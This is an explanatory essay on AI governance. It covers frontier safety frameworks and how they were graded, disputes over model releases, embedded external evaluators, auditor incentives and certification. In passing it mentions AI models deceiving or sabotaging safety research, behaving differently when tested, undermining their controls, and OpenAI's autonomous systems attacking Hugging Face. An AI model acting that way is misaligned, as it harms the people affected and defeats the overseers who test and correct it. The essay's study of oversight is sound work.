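*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state AI bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals failed and that the ones that became law were modest and largely mirrored what the industry was already doing. Legislators largely accepted developers' own practices from the start, whereas the judges Edelman studied took decades to accept employers' own structures as compliance. This was partly because developers knew far more about the technology than legislators did.

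In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that nobody routinely checks whether developers keep their word. It points out that California's attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits.

### Grading the frameworks

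At least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%.

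The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, used a different method in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of experts read evidence on nine companies and gave each a letter grade for its framework, among other things. The table shows the companies that both reviews covered.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
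|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two reviews rank the companies almost identically, although some frameworks changed between them. That makes it less likely that the rankings depend on one group's judgment. The low percentages are harder to interpret because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company currently meets. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the AI company G42, which came third with 24%.

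None of the 12 companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had thought of. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

The most interesting result for templates is the "peer ceiling", which the researchers calculated by combining the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted the provisions behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. It could do so by copying paragraphs from its competitors' websites, without running any new tests.

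Copying could still be worthwhile, because a company that copies a commitment to an outside audit gives regulators in California something to enforce. But the grades measure what companies have promised, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with a detailed framework it ignores, or badly with a short framework despite excellent private practices. They say that closing the gap would make people safer only if better frameworks go with lower risk, which they assume and do not test.

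The Future of Life Institute looked at a wider range of evidence, including safety test results, but it couldn't verify what companies said about themselves either. Neither review recorded how much staff time companies spent on frameworks or what those staff would otherwise have done, so neither can show whether the frameworks displaced safety work.

### When a framework gets in the way of a release

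A better test of a framework is whether a company follows it when doing so is burdensome. The clearest dispute so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

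Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but accepted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

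Even if OpenAI was right about what its framework meant, the case exposes a weakness in laws of this kind. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. A regulator that disagreed would first have to show what the framework required. Vague wording therefore protects developers, and SB 53 gives them a new reason to prefer it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

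Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's own account of this case and three others. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026, Google released an improved version of its "Deep Think" mode and at first pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. When pressed, it said it had done additional evaluations. The Midas Project suspects the improvement came from a new model, but Google said it came from the older one.

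Anthropic's case is different because the company changed its rules openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. In February 2026, the company dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but his comment suggests that a strict framework could make testing worse, just as a duty to fix problems can discourage companies from looking for them.

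The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. The companies' position has some merit, because a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But that position also means that a framework offers the least protection when competition is strongest.

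Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the voluntary policy, with categories of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The Midas Project is a critic of the company, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and graded it for that reason. A company could have a good reason to keep two documents, since it may be willing to try an ambitious commitment only if it can revise it without risking a fine. Even so, the state can enforce the weaker document, while compliance with the stronger one depends on the company's goodwill.

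These cases come mostly from a group that looks for broken promises, so they can't show how often developers keep their promises. A broader study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Outsiders can rarely check a company's security the way they can check for a watermark.

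### Templates for AI safety cases

A framework sets out how a developer will handle its models in general, while a safety case, like the Nimrod's, deals with one system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before major decisions, partly to explain how they have followed their framework where it leaves room for judgement.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted a reusable outline for one kind of argument, that a model isn't capable enough to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. The developer fills it in step by step:

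1. Describe how the harm could happen. For example, an amateur criminal might use the model to break into a company's network.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exploiting a known flaw in a practice server.
3. Specify the conditions of the test, including what tools the model has and how many attempts it gets.
4. Report the results and explain why failure at the test tasks means that the model couldn't help with the real attack.

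Developers already do most of these things separately. The template makes them write down the reasoning that connects the steps, where weaknesses are most likely to go unnoticed. If a model failed because the testers gave it poor tools, a reader can see that the third step doesn't support the fourth. Developers have to supply the argument themselves, so this sort of template should be harder to complete without thinking than a ready-made policy. Goemans and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept, and nobody appears to have tested whether developers who use it find more dangers than those who don't.

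*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on older safety-critical industries, where engineers start the safety case when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. If an AI developer writes the case just before a release, the model is already finished and the company has strong reasons to want it approved. The Nimrod team started its safety case even later, after the aircraft had been in service for decades.

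AI also changes faster than aircraft do. In 2024 a developer could plausibly argue that its model was too weak to help a skilled hacker much. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. A developer could not honestly complete the fourth step of the template for a model like that. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, which requires different evidence, such as the results of determined attempts to get past them.

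## Design choices for AI governance, judged by this evidence

When an AI developer claims its safeguards prevent misuse, somebody else needs to check the claim. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that commits them to outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

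The accord's first deadline is December 31, 2026. Each company has agreed that by then it will hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, so the accord's value depends on what the contract lets the auditor do.

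Two of the companies have published terms for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see more of its models and records than earlier testers did. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

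The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests |
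| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls in those categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, but can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce publishes, but not its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

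### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who needs a client's next fee has a reason to please that client. Of the six design choices, the choice of who pays the auditor has the best evidence because the Gujarat experiment randomised it, although the same reform also added re-checks and bonuses.

Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh evaluation could therefore damage two business relationships. Anthropic agrees that this arrangement is not ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

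The nonprofits are in a better position. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace, but does not pay it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to do without fees from the companies it evaluates.

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the company it evaluates. OpenAI chose its evaluators, has to approve the individual Transluce staff, and decides whether to grant any extra access they request. Transluce also hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, on terms the two sides have yet to settle. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish something embarrassing to OpenAI in January.

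Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is plainly not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This second problem is easier to fix, since a law could guarantee access. Reducing the social ties may take years, because few people know how to test the most capable models and many of them know one another.

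A public body could choose evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. There seems to be enough money for this. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which averages at least $400 million a year between them.

The hardest objection to random assignment is that an evaluator may not understand an AI company's systems, whereas any honest engineer with the right instruments can probably do a decent audit of a textile plant. A government could also pick evaluators for political reasons. One compromise would be to assign evaluators only from a qualified list and let the developer reject a candidate over a security risk or conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government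 support for evaluators, including how to fund them, by December 15.

### The penalty for a false report

Who pays the auditor matters less if someone re-checks the auditor's work. The Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and describes a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

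Suppose a false clean report is worth $500,000 to an auditor, perhaps because the client would otherwise take its business elsewhere. A reviewer re-checks 10% of reports, chosen at random, and catches every false one among them. An auditor who lies gains $500,000 and faces a 10% chance of a penalty *F*. Lying stops paying when

0.10 × *F* > $500,000,

so the penalty must exceed $5 million. If re-checks miss half of the false reports, the chance of getting caught falls to 5%, and the penalty must exceed $10 million.

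These figures apply if the auditor keeps the $500,000 even when caught. If it has to give the money back, the thresholds fall slightly, to $4.5 million and $9.5 million.

A small firm may not have $10 million. If it is worth $2 million, a larger fine won't deter it any more than a $2 million one, so the reviewer would need to catch more than a quarter of false reports. If re-checks miss half of the false reports they cover, the reviewer would have to re-check over half of all reports.

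AI also has very few audit reports to sample. If six developers each had one audit a year, re-checking 10% of them would mean one re-check every 20 months. It would make more sense to repeat some of the tests in every audit. Suppose a report contains 20 invented results and a reviewer has a 10% chance of repeating each test. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a penalty of around $570,000 would be enough to deter the fabrication. But if the whole report depends on one misleading result, the chance of catching it is only 10%.

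Heavy penalties can also drive away honest auditors. If 10% of reports are re-checked and the penalty is $10 million, a reviewer who wrongly condemns one in ten of the honest reports they re-check would cost an honest auditor an average of $100,000 per report. Such mistakes are a real possibility with AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A sensible rule would therefore punish auditors who invent or hide evidence, but not those who make reasonable judgements that turn out to be wrong.

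Some researchers would make an auditor's whole business depend on a licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private regulators and requires developers to hire one. The government sets the results it wants and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve them.

Developers would still choose their regulator, so they could look for the most lenient. The researchers Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market and found another danger. If governments reward private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies may learn to adjust to how hard the regulators look, which gives the regulators little reason to improve their methods. The researchers recommend rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. This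 recommendation comes from a mathematical model, and following it would require the government to find out what a regulator missed.

### Whether admitting a weakness is punished

Companies that disclosed weak controls before a restatement were more likely to face lawsuits and lose their executives than companies that had kept quiet. An AI developer that admits to a dangerous flaw could expect similar treatment, and its competitors might also learn something useful from the admission. The accounting evidence is fairly good, though not experimental, and it applies to AI mostly by analogy.

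A company's public report can express more certainty than the private version. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had read the private report, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

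The public wording was defensible, and there is no proof that fear of the reaction influenced it. But it stated a firm limit where the company had doubts, and this came to light only because an outsider with access to the private version pointed it out.

Anthropic then used its right to redact METR's follow-up assessment, which came out in November. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right, to explain the limits of Apollo's work at OpenAI, essential to the project.

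Such a right burdens a company very little, and every audit contract could include it. It doesn't solve the underlying problem, because readers still can't check the conclusions. The full version could go to somebody with the power to act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above OpenAI's managers will see any bad news, but a regulator won't receive it through this arrangement.

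A government could reduce penalties for companies that report their own problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. An AI regulator could do the same, and punish concealment more heavily.

Critics of leniency can reply that a reckless developer would confess and carry on. Short and Toffel's work on polluting plants partly supports this worry, since plants with poor records were less likely to keep a promise to police themselves. A regulator could deny leniency to repeat offenders and set a deadline for repairs. It should also leave victims free to claim compensation, although disclosure would then never be entirely safe for the company.

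### Reading documents or testing the system

There is strong evidence that direct tests find faults that document reviews can miss. The health department's auditors could read a clinic's encryption policy without learning whether anyone had encrypted the drive, while scans of websites found many "reject" buttons that didn't work. There is weaker evidence that anyone then repairs the faults. Whether they do depends on the consequences for those who leave faults unrepaired.

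For AI, the system includes more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

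OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it was also making a case for its own work.

OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different task. Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls, whether determined testing can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (reward-based training) for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will examine how well those tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire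 will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

These are real examinations of the system, but critics say they are too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

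OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported concerns in early December that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Von Arx's complaint is a reminder that some documents are very informative. An employee's message about a failed test is better evidence than a policy written for an auditor. METR based a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Those sources can reveal a lot if the company is open, but the evaluator has to know what to ask for, whereas someone who works in the building may come across a problem by accident.

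Giving evaluators deep access also creates a security risk. METR has reported two incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time, but someone trying to steal a developer's secrets might well start with its evaluators. Having evaluators work on the developer's own premises and devices reduces this risk but gives the developer more control over how they work.

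### Legal credit for a certificate

Certificates that protect companies in court could persuade developers to accept checks they would otherwise refuse, but would also give them a reason to seek the easiest certificate available. The 1,024 opinions sampled by Edelman and colleagues are good evidence that judges can come to accept a structure without asking whether it works. It is not yet known whether judges would treat AI certificates the same way.

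A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would in its original form have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate could have used it as a defence when sued over an injury or property damage.

Supporters of such schemes argue that private experts can update their requirements faster than a legislature can, and that the legal protection would make the extra safety work worthwhile for developers. But an injured person would have to overcome a certificate based on evidence the developer may keep confidential. Competition between verifiers could make this worse. If one verifier requires three months of tests and another two weeks, and both certificates give the same protection, most developers will be strongly tempted to choose the second.

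A weaker form of credit would keep some of the incentive. A court could treat a certificate as one piece of evidence, and ignore it if the developer had hidden something from the verifier or had changed the model substantially since the tests. Under HIPAA, recognised security practices can reduce a fine but don't cancel it. Fewer developers would volunteer for an audit in return for weaker credit, so this approach works best where the law requires the audit anyway.

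Insurance would replace legal credit with a financial stake. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance against losses the agents cause. An insurer that approves a dangerous product may have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary certifier keeps its fee. Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers helped establish in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, is a respectable precedent.

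The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers usually do much less to reduce their customers' risks than the theory predicts. An insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or excluding certain losses than by inspecting customers.

Insurance is also a poor fit for catastrophes. If a policy covers losses up to $50 million, a 1% chance of a $50 million accident and a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident both cost the insurer $500,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to treat them differently. Insurance-backed certificates could be useful for common, moderate harms, such as a customer-service agent that gives away refunds, where insurers can learn from claims. They offer much less protection against the disasters that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

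### How detailed the standard should be

A detailed standard is easy to enforce but may require the wrong things, while a broad one lets each company adapt it or evade it. The evidence is mixed. Companies' controls declined in relative terms after the lighter AS 5 replaced AS 2, which suggests that giving people fewer instructions does not always free them to do better work, but that was a single change in one field.

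The White House accord is one of the broader designs. It sets a January deadline for each company's internal standards, so two companies could both meet it with very different rules. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own standards would not report that those standards were weak.

Detailed requirements would be most useful for how tests are described. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. The software around a model, or harness, can also let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A standard could therefore require evaluators to report which harness and how much computing power they used, and how many attempts the model had. Reporting these details would make it harder to present a weak test as a strong one, though developers would still have to work out how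 to build a safe model.

Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions evaluators need. If METR and Apollo did the same, readers could compare the three arrangements without piecing them together from announcements.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues have proposed a broader scheme for auditing frontier AI. It has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so a customer could see whether an auditor spent two weeks reading summaries or had access to everything. But a high level could easily mislead people into thinking a model is safe, when an auditor could also establish with great confidence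 that it is dangerous.

The usual objection to detailed rules is that AI changes too quickly. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, since a test that was difficult in January may be trivial by December. It is a weaker argument against requiring evaluators to disclose how they tested, because that requirement would apply just as well to next year's models. Detailed rules do take more work to maintain, since somebody has to revise them as testing methods change.

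### Where a shared template should stop

The first statement below is from a hypothetical template for an AI developer's risk report. The second is how a developer that has looked at its own systems might rewrite it.

The shared version reads, "The company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour and responds promptly to alerts." The specific version reads, "Monitoring covers 46 of the 50 internal tools that can run the unreleased model. The other four can change the code used for training, and nobody has reviewed their logs since August. The head of security will disconnect them on Friday."

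A company could adopt the first statement without knowing whether it was true, but to write the second, someone had to count the tools and find the four exceptions. This suggests that a template can supply the questions, definitions and layout, but shouldn't supply answers that depend on facts about the organisation.

This limit fits the record in healthcare, where a model privacy notice is useful but a copied risk analysis isn't, and in Gujarat, where honest and false audits used the same format. But this evidence is indirect, because no study has assigned templates to some organisations and not to others, then compared how many accidents they had.

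For AI developers, the shared part could include the format for reporting incidents, the terms of an evaluator's access, and a table of redacted evidence like METR's. The developer would have to write its own account of how its model could cause harm, why its tests represent that danger, and what remains unresolved. An auditor could then ask to see the evidence for a few of those statements.

People who start with a blank page may forget ordinary hazards, which is the best argument for giving them more of a template. A long list of known hazards is easy to share and could prevent some foolish omissions, but it can also stop people from looking for anything that isn't on it. A team could get the benefits of both the blank page and the list by writing down its own hazards before opening the shared list.

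The specific part is expensive, especially for small companies that build products on another company's model. They can't examine how the model was trained, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try. The model's developer should supply that analysis once, and each customer should add what only it knows. For example, a clinic that uses a chatbot to answer patients would need to find out which records the chatbot can open and who reads its answers before patients see them.
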